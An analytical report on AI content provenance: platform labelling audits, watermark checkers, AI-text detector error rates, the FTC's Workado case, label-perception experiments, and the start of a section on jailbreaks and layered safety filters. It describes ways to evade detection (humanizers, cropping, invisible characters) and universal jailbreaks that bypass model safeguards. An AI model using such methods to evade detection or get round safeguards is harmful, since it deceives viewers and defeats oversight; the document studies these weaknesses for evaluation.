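A watermark that survives every alteration in the laboratory can still be of no use to viewers, because the platform decides whether to look for it and what to display. A field audit tests the whole process, from creating the file to displaying it. The tester makes an image or video with an AI tool, checks which marks the file carries, posts it as an ordinary user would, and records what a viewer sees. Because the tester made the file, there is no dispute that it is AI-made. A careful tester also downloads the posted copy and checks it for marks again, since a missing label alone does not show which step failed.

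### From one video to 516 posts

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the smallest of these audits. In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's app Sora and confirmed that it had a C2PA manifest identifying it as made with generative AI in Sora. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight stripped the manifest. Only YouTube displayed any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

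The test used only one video, so it cannot give a failure rate for any platform. But if all seven platforms normally labelled 95 per cent of such videos, they would be very unlikely to all miss this one.

TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Google was the only platform owner to comment on the record. Its spokesperson said the standard was one part of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time.

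Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit the same autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok, speaking only on background, did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

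In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since the autumn. Only paying members can see the full results of both audits, so most readers cannot recount the posts or calculate a rate for each generator.

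### Why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67 per cent

The IPTC, a news industry standards body, explained much of the March result. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's content. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three companies' marks, which would produce a score of 67 per cent if the three had supplied similar numbers of files.

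LinkedIn's 67 per cent depends on the mix of generators Indicator tested, so it is not the chance that LinkedIn will label any given AI picture. A picture from OpenAI was almost certain to get a label there, while one from Meta was almost certain not to. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100 per cent. Files from the same generator tend to pass or fail together, so the effective number of trials is far below 200. Indicator also found that the upload device affected the outcome.

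Meta, OpenAI and Google all used the same standard term for AI-generated media, from an IPTC vocabulary called Digital Source Type, but stored it in different places. Meta put it in the picture's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in C2PA manifests that followed different versions of the C2PA specification. Based on which labels each platform detected, the IPTC inferred that Instagram read ordinary metadata but not manifests, and that LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest seemed to read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.

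The IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both places. It has an interest in seeing its own vocabulary used, but the advice follows from the results, since Instagram and LinkedIn would each have been able to read at least one of the marks in a file that had both.

### Where the label gets lost

Viewers may not see a label because the generator added no mark, uploading removed it, the platform ignored it, or the platform put the label where few people look. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Drowning in AI Slop* to tell these causes apart.

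On 21 September 2026, the testers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They checked each file for marks with four free tools, then posted it to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from an empty account. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. After 24 hours, they recorded whether the platform had added an AI label, then downloaded the posts and checked for marks again. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent).

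Sorting their results by the type of mark shows large differences between platforms:

| Mark in the file before upload | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable C2PA manifest | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Other AI metadata, no readable manifest | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Visible watermark only | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All files | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |

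**The generator adds no mark.** Both files from the AI company Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. They account for only five of the 23 missing labels, so most failures in this sample happened after generation. Leaving out the Luma files raises the labelling rate from 61 to 65 per cent. Whether a generator adds a mark can also change over time. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added no manifest, but the video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site a year later had one.

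Most of the original marks were missing from files that had been uploaded to the platforms and downloaded again. The exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find, which fits Young and colleagues' judgement that watermarks outlast metadata on platforms. A platform can still label a post if it reads the manifest before discarding it, but the next platform then receives a file with no manifest to read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that people download.

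WITNESS (2026) reviewed manifests in circulation on major platforms. In a letter to a California senator, it wrote that one of the most common ways files lose their provenance is through software that crops or re-encodes them without creating a new manifest. The letter gives no count of these cases.

**The platform ignores the mark.** TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods but labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, though both had readable manifests. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe or CapCut, though those files also had manifests. Across the four platforms, 10 of the 38 uploads with a readable manifest got no label. An outside tester cannot tell whether the platform failed to read the manifest or read it and chose not to show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read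 the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In a larger collection of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60 per cent of Instagram's AI labels and 82 per cent of YouTube's were directly visible. The 61 per cent labelling rate in the upload test includes labels shown only in the description, so someone scrolling past would see a label on a smaller share of posts.

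### How quickly the results go out of date

In September, Instagram labelled all five files made with tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose images it had mostly failed to label in March. If its labelling rate had still been one in seven, the chance of it labelling all five would have been about one in 17,000, assuming the uploads were independent. Files from the same company are probably not independent, but even with one result per company the chance would have been only one in 343, so luck is a poor explanation. Either Instagram had changed, or the two teams' files or upload methods differed in a way that affected labelling.

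YouTube, by contrast, labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. With only one video, the difference could reflect a change at YouTube or something unusual about that video.

Platforms have continued to revise their systems. *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reported in July that TikTok was expanding its AI detection and joining C2PA's steering committee. In November, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing an automated way to find and tag AI posts. By December, Instagram was putting more responsibility on the people who post, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). The September test counted only labels that platforms added automatically, so it would not measure the effect of Instagram's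 change.

The quick changes bear on a dispute about why labelling fails. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, said platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they chose to prioritise it. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, commenting on Indicator's first audit, allowed for real technical obstacles but wanted companies to name them. Instagram labelled all 11 files with manifests, which suggests that a large platform faces no technical obstacle to acting on intact manifests. Labelling files that have lost their marks is much harder.

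### Posts already in circulation

The people who supplied files for these upload tests left the marks in place. Someone who wants to deceive may remove them before uploading, so the tests are close to a best case. To study what users see, researchers collect existing posts and judge for themselves which ones are AI-made.

In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms and examined 500 of them closely. They judged 75 to be deepfakes, meaning generated or altered content realistic enough for a viewer to mistake it for the truth. Of these, 43 came from searches for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and the rest from searches for AI terms. Only 14 of the 43 (33 per cent) had a platform's AI label, including labels that creators had chosen to add. With so few posts, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 20 to 47 per cent.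 The deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers could not be certain which posts were AI-made. They counted a post as generated or altered only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs had an AI label from the platform. The true labelling rate for deepfakes could therefore be higher or lower than 33 per cent.

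An earlier study by AI Forensics, a European research group, found labels on about half of the AI posts in TikTok's search results in 2025. On Instagram it found labels on 23 per cent, but this was three posts out of only 13.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite studies in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If that effect holds on real platforms, a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes could make the others more persuasive.

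### The companies' own checking tools

A reader who sees no label can try a checking tool from the company that may have made the picture. Since August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have put pressure on AI companies to offer such tools. That month, Indicator and WITNESS published a census of them. They chose thirteen companies whose traffic passed the threshold in the California law:

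- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

Indicator and WITNESS found no dedicated public detection tool for seven of the thirteen. Such tools may still have existed, because some are hard to find. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) noted that TikTok had launched its own detector "discreetly" over the summer.

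Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the tools they found. Only one tool recognised every image made by its own company's generator. That tool's name and the results for each company are behind Indicator's paywall. Even if all 243 tests had used the successful tool, zero misses would only rule out a miss rate above 1.2 per cent. If the tests had been split equally among the six tools, the limit for each would be about 7 per cent.

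Reuters had tested one of these tools more closely a month earlier. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) examined a detector that Meta had just previewed. The detector looks for Content Seal, the watermark Meta puts in images from its generator Muse Image. According to *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (Hiru News, 2026), which carried the Reuters report, the tool recognised all 40 original images but missed 22 after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

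Because Reuters tested the same images before and after cropping, the crop is the obvious cause of the failures. With 40 images, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate on similar crops is about 40 to 69 per cent. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits but could be lost in heavy cropping. This explanation is plausible, since cropping also defeated some of the open watermarks in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark. But people often crop pictures before reposting them, so the weakness affects ordinary use.

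Each company's verification tool recognises only marks that the company supports, so someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several tools. When the EBU reviewed the tools in September, OpenAI's did not accept video and Meta's accepted videos only up to 50 megabytes. Google's tool failed to recognise the EBU's photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

### AI labels on real photographs

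The upload audits used only AI-made files, so they measured missed labels but not false ones. A platform that put an AI label on every post would have scored 100 per cent in all of them. The evidence on false labels is mostly complaints. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported in September that users had seen Instagram's label on photographs edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) described similar complaints from people who make a point of not using AI. These complaints show that false labels happen, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many real photographs the platforms checked.

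People whose own work is mislabelled as AI-generated may have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined platforms' policies and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered appeals against such labels. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube has since let creators remove labels that come from its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

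A field audit could measure false labels by posting camera photographs, some unedited and some with ordinary edits, alongside the AI images. The tester would know how the photographs were made as surely as how the AI images were made.

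## AI detectors: advertised accuracy, independent tests and single scores

AI detectors can return a verdict on text, images, audio or video from any source, unlike tools that look for a company's own marks. Companies advertise them with accuracy figures such as 98 or 99.98 per cent. How far a verdict can be trusted depends on the detector's false positive and false negative rates, and on the base rate, which is the share of the tested material that is AI-generated and does not depend on the detector.

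### How often an alarm is right

A hypothetical detector catches 99 per cent of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-made ones. Someone runs it on 100,000 items.

| | If 2% are AI-made | If 0.1% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 2,000 | 100 |
| AI-made items flagged | 1,980 | 99 |
| Human-made items | 98,000 | 99,900 |
| Human-made items flagged | 980 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 9% |

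If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

A detector's alarm multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by t/f, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 99 here. If 2 per cent of items are AI-made, the odds rise from 1:49 to about 2:1. If only 0.1 per cent of items are AI-made, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:10.

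When AI-made items are rare, nearly all the room for making a detector's alarms more reliable is in its false positive rate. If 0.1 per cent of items are AI-made, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other items is right in only 9 per cent of its alarms. Cutting its false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that to about half.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a weaker detector in a classroom, one that correctly classifies 95 per cent of AI essays and 95 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of all the essays are AI-written, 16 per cent of those it flags are AI-written, and this figure rises to 95 per cent if half of all the essays are. Instructors rarely know which case is closer to their own class.

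Checking only essays that already look suspicious raises the base rate of AI-written essays, so a flag should be more reliable there than in a check of the whole class. But this works only if the suspicion rests on something the detector doesn't measure. If the instructor was suspicious because the prose was smooth, and the detector also responds to smooth prose, the flag adds little evidence.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays, a student who hands in 40 has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a person's style carries over from one essay to the next. Fewer students would then get a false alarm, but those who did would get several, and each new flag would look like confirmation of the last.

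### What "98 per cent" can mean

Many detectors give a score as well as a verdict. Readers will probably take "98% AI-generated" to mean a 98 per cent chance that AI wrote the text. According to Schnell, the score could instead be a model's raw output rescaled to look like a probability, a rank within some reference collection, a measure of similarity, or the share of sentences that look AI-made.

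A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often items are AI-made, so that 98 per cent of the items scored at 98 per cent are AI-made. A detector calibrated on one collection may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a company calibrates its detector on a collection in which half the texts are AI-made. A score of 98 per cent then multiplies the odds that a text is AI-made by 49. If a school uses the detector where 2 per cent of essays are AI-made, the odds start at 1 to 49, so an essay with the same score has a 50 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only 0.1 per cent of essays are AI-made, the chance is about 5 per cent.

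The detector or its user turns a score into a verdict by applying a threshold and flagging everything at or above it. As with watermark decoders, a higher threshold means fewer false positives but more misses. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) shows how much this trade-off differs between products. The two economists, at the University of Chicago's business school, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. They had four AI models write counterparts, then ran everything through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open one based on the language model RoBERTa.

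GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the human passages at a threshold of 0.1 and the same share at 0.9, so practically every human passage it got wrong scored at least 0.9. A user who acted only on scores that high would have avoided almost none of these errors.

Originality.ai had the opposite problem and gave low scores to text that AI had written. When Claude Opus 4 wrote passages modelled on novels, the detector scored the AI passage higher than the human one in 99.99 per cent of pairs, but by an average of only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the best threshold for novels, 0.0032, it missed 0.2 per cent of these passages. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37 per cent of Claude Opus 4's passages across all genres. A score of 0.05 on a novel was probably strong evidence of AI writing, though most people would take it to mean that a human wrote the text.

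Pangram's best threshold also varied, from 0.0021 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. This mattered much less in practice because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. At any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, it flagged at most 0.1 per cent of human passages and missed at most 3.8 per cent of any model's passages.

Because the scales differ, Jabarian and Imas suggest that users first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they can accept, and then set each detector's threshold to meet it. This is sensible, but the sample must be large enough to test the cap. Their strictest cap was 0.01 per cent. One false positive among 1,992 human passages is a rate of 0.05 per cent, so meeting that cap in the sample just means having no false positives.

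A threshold set on one kind of text may also fail on another. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set the thresholds of nine detector configurations so that each flagged 1 per cent of unaltered human documents, then altered the documents. After paraphrasing, false positive rates ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Adding invisible characters raised one method's rate to 98 per cent, while four methods had rates of 0. Most other changes, including misspellings, had little effect. Testers usually alter only the AI-made texts, to see whether they escape detection, so they would miss these failures. Someone who wanted to discredit a human writer could exploit them in a reversal attack.

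### Workado's 98 per cent

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it mixes the two kinds of error:

accuracy = bt + (1 − b)(1 − f)

An AI detector's advertised accuracy is hard to use without its error rates and the mix of texts it was tested on. If 2 per cent of the texts are AI-generated, a detector that never flags anything is 98 per cent accurate.

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed that its text detector was over 98 per cent accurate on all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned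 to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy.

In testing, the model was right about 53 per cent of the time on non-academic text. In the FTC's announcement, this figure is the accuracy on general-purpose content, which would make the tool little better than a coin toss if half the content was AI-made. In the legal notice, it is the accuracy on AI-generated text, which would mean that the tool missed about 47 per cent of AI text. That figure would not show how often the tool wrongly labelled human writing as AI-generated.

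The FTC approved its final order against Workado 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well any AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC says it must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports. The proposed order covered detectors for images and video as well as text. It also required Workado to publish a statement of its evidence on any web page with such a claim, within a day of making the claim. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

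The FTC objected that Workado lacked evidence for its claim of 98 per cent accuracy, especially on the kind of text its customers were checking. The case did not establish that such accuracy is impossible. Even a detector that was 98 per cent accurate on student essays would have faced the same objection if its seller had no evidence that it was as accurate on the text customers were checking.

### Commercial text detectors in independent tests

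Larger companies make similar claims. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, reports a false positive rate below 1 per cent for whole documents and below 4 per cent for single sentences, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Pangram advertises 99.98 per cent accuracy. In 2023 researchers tested 14 detectors, not including Pangram, and judged them neither accurate nor reliable. The best products have clearly improved since then, at least on plain AI text.

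In the Chicago study, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5 and missed between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. Jabarian and Imas conclude that it was far ahead of its rivals, which is true for false alarms. GPTZero flagged 0.7 per cent of human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent, and the open RoBERTa detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, flagged 95 per cent. Pangram's lead on misses is less obvious, because at the same threshold GPTZero missed fewer passages from three of the four models. Pangram's advantage was larger on passages shorter than 50 words and on AI text that a commercial "humanizer" had rewritten to evade detection. GPTZero missed roughly half or more of the rewritten passages in most categories, whereas Pangram caught nearly all the longer ones.

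Pangram raised no false alarms in 1,992 passages, which puts an upper limit of 0.15 per cent on its false positive rate if the passages are independent. That is good enough for many uses, though perhaps not for screening a large site. If the true rate were 0.15 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the site's items were AI-made, only about 40 per cent of Pangram's alarms would be correct.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested mid-2026 versions of the same three companies' detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. It then gave three recent models five passages by each writer and had them write something new in the same style. It also had the models write on the same subjects from a short, plain request. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology.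 About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. The researchers had an AI model polish each abstract and write a new one from the article alone.

| Test | Texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Human, before 2020 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas | AI counterparts | 97–99% | 97–100% |
| Epoch AI | Human, before 2022 | 0% | 0% |
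| Epoch AI | AI, plain request | 100% | 99% |
| Epoch AI | AI, imitating a writer | 90% | 89% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts polished by AI | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| Karr and colleagues | New abstracts by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| Karr and colleagues | AI versions after a humanizer | 2–3% | 4% |

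The rows for older human writing agree closely, and Pangram made no false alarms in any of the three studies. The samples are smaller than they look, though. Epoch AI took five passages from each writer. If a detector gets either all or none of a writer's passages right, the 495 passages count as only 99 trials, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 0.6 to 3 per cent. Errors can cluster by genre too, as in Originality.ai's results from the same test, where 16 of the 19 human passages it flagged were fiction.

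Imitating a writer helped AI text evade detection mainly in scientific writing. Pangram missed 25 of 99 imitations of scientific writing but only one of 99 imitations of fiction. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations written by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss, because no passage was partly written by a human. Counting it as a detection would cut Pangram's overall miss rate from 10 to 6 per cent.

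The flags on recent abstracts are the hardest to interpret, because they could be false alarms or the researchers could have used AI. Karr and colleagues rightly refuse to call them false positives. They point out that Pangram flagged 27 per cent of recent theology abstracts and 2 per cent of recent chemistry ones, and that abstracts with more long and academic words tended to score higher. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the usual style of those fields is unlikely to explain the flags by itself. Either researchers had used AI for some of the recent abstracts, or people in those fields had started to write differently.

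The paper's main criticism is that detectors flag honest editing and miss deliberate evasion. The evidence for missed evasion is strong for the one humanizer tested. Pangram had done well against a different humanizer in Chicago, but it did not do well against this one. Whether detectors flag honest editing depends on what counts as honest. The instruction asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, which allows much more than correcting grammar. A detector that flags the result may be right about where the wording came from, but the flag does not show whether the ideas are the author's or whether the school allowed that kind of help.

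The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) reports much worse results. Security researchers tested five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 papers submitted to leading security conferences before ChatGPT was released, and on AI-written versions of the same papers. False positive rates ranged from 0.05 to 68.6 per cent and false negative rates from 0.3 to 99.6 per cent. Two of the five did well until the researchers had the AI use more complex vocabulary. Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, argues that nobody should use such tools to decide cases that can end a career, or to estimate how much of the scientific literature AI has written.

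Indicator tested Pangram alone for weaknesses in June 2026. In early trials, the tool tended to classify AI text as human if it rhymed or repeated itself. The tester then built a set of 588 such texts, and Pangram misjudged 86 per cent of them. Because these texts were chosen to target a known weakness, that figure does not estimate how often Pangram fails on essays or news. Small changes in word order could also reverse its verdict on short passages. After running 2,154 samples in all, the tester was relatively impressed with Pangram's robustness but worried that people treat its verdicts as infallible.

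### Why good and bad results can both be correct

Part of the disagreement arises because the products differ. The range across five detectors, from 0.05 to 68.6 per cent, means that some detectors on sale work and others don't. Results for one version may also not hold for the next, since companies update their tools without notice.

The texts matter as much. Schnell explains this with a limit that applies to every detector. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI does. The total variation distance between them is

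TV = ½ × the sum of |P_A(x) − P_H(x)| over all texts x

It is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. When half the texts are AI-made, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

If TV is 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Better engineering can bring a product closer to this limit but not past it, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do better. A longer text can contain more evidence, which fits the weaker results on very short passages. An AI that imitates a particular writer moves P_A towards P_H, which fits Epoch AI's higher miss rates.

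There is also no single P_H. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write very differently, and an AI model's writing changes with its version and instructions. A test therefore measures the difference between one group of human texts and one group of AI texts. Schnell gives the example of two studies of non-native English writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the essays as AI, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from a US graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues tested general tools on a group their makers may not have had in mind, while Jiang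 and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of essay.

Liang and colleagues traced much of their result to perplexity, a measure of how hard each word is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a limited English vocabulary. When they asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false positive rate fell to 12 per cent, even though the essays now contained some AI writing.

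Fancy words can make a text look more human or more like AI to a detector. They made Liang's essays and Florida's AI-written papers look more human, but in the abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, long and academic words went with higher AI scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 pairs of documents before and after professional language editing, with the same author and content in each pair. Some of its 13 detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. A tester therefore has to find out in which direction style shifts each detector's scores.

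### Pictures, voices and field cases

Detectors for other media also had mixed results in tests. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reports on more than 1,000 scans the newspaper ran in 2026 with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many identified a simple AI picture of two people laughing, although ChatGPT failed to do so moments after making it. The tools had more trouble with an image of an invented seaside port, possibly because some companies train them mainly on faces for fraud checks. Few could analyse video. Seven could check audio, and of these Sensity and Resemble.ai did best, detecting AI voices and music even after heavy alteration.

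Overall, the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones, so a "fake" result gives a fact-checker stronger evidence than a "real" one. "Real" results were least reliable for real photographs partly altered with AI. For example, the White House posted an altered photograph of an arrested woman, and most of the detectors classified it as real.

The newspaper made or chose its test files and could get good copies, but people who investigate suspected fakes usually have to work with what they are sent. Through WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, journalists and fact-checkers can have experts analyse suspicious media. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36 per cent of the cases gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality or detectors trained on unrepresentative data. The announcement mentions more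 than 40 real cases. If the percentage is based on about that many, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 20 to 50 per cent.

Accuracy benchmarks usually require a verdict on every file, so they cannot record that a file was too damaged to judge. A detector that returns "inconclusive" on a third of difficult files may be more useful than one that guesses, but it will score lower on such a benchmark.

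WITNESS proposed its own benchmark, called TRIED, to judge whether a detector is useful in practice. It has six parts:

- performance in real-world conditions
- transparency and explainability
- accessibility to the people who need the tool
- fairness and representation
- durability as AI models and attacks change
- fit with the rest of a verification process

This checklist will not produce a single figure for ranking products. Several of its items would have exposed Workado's problem earlier than an accuracy score could, because a buyer who asked about the model's training data would have learned that it was the wrong kind of text.

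### How people read the labels

Most people never see a detector's error rates, only a label, and experiments suggest that many read the label as a sign of whether the post is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 news posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, and another saw every AI picture labelled. For the remaining group, a third of the posts were wrongly marked, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones did.

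Labels helped slightly with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims with AI pictures. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without one. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

To see the net effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard measure from psychology:

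d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a higher d′ means people are better at telling true from false. d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is small and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it is stronger evidence against the idea that labels make people think harder about every post.

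People were also suspicious of labels that were working properly. In the group where every label was correct, 67 per cent said they had noticed AI pictures without a label, though the question may have suggested that answer. Even so, 76 per cent of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

In the evidence so far, content without a label gains a little unearned trust when other content is labeled. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, half of those AI pictures had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the pictures that had them by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled pictures by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated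 Media Online* found the same kind of gain in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels in those experiments also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true, and willingness to share them.

Genuine photographs deserve the extra trust, so the harm comes only from the fakes that a platform misses. As a rough calculation, if a label lowers a fake's credibility by five units and the lack of one raises it by one, labelling more than one fake in six lowers the average credibility of all fakes. A platform that labels a third of its deepfakes would therefore still do some good overall. But the missed fakes become more convincing, and a deceiver who knows how to avoid the label gets that benefit every time. The calculation also assumes that unlabelled fakes gain just as much credibility when labels are rarer than in the experiment.

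Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for text headlines. Labels on text seem to have limited effects in other ways too. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a probability sample of UK adults, which generalises better than the volunteer panels common in this field. The label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Most people believed the label, but the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average whether it named an AI or a human expert as the writer.

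In an experiment with more than 400 people, reported by The Debrief, disclosing that AI had produced science posts made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. This is one fairly small study, and the researchers had not expected false posts to gain credibility. The result still fits the broader pattern that people use AI labels to judge more than where something came from.

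A label's wording can change how people respond to it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), summarising earlier work, separates labels that describe how something was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only named AI as the source did little to reduce people's intention to engage with those posts. Warnings about harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A detector can't support such a warning by itself, because it estimates only whether AI made the content, so someone also has to check the claim.

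These experiments tested labels in words. There is much less evidence on how people interpret a percentage, or whether they would trust it less if it were shown with error rates. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on the effects of telling people how likely a labelling system is to be wrong.

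## Tests of the safety filters in AI models

Unlike labels and detectors, safety filters act before harmful content reaches anyone. People test them with jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks. A single one works on most prohibited requests in a field, such as biological weapons, so someone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no filters.

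### How the layers fit together

A large AI service combines several filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the abilities, risks and safeguards of a family of three models, describes these:

- trained refusals
- activation classifiers on two of the three models, which monitor signals inside the model as it writes and can pause the answer for a further check
- a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and a second model blocks high-risk answers
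- account enforcement, which looks for patterns across a user's activity and can end in a ban

A harmful answer normally reaches the user only if every layer fails on the same request. For two layers,

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

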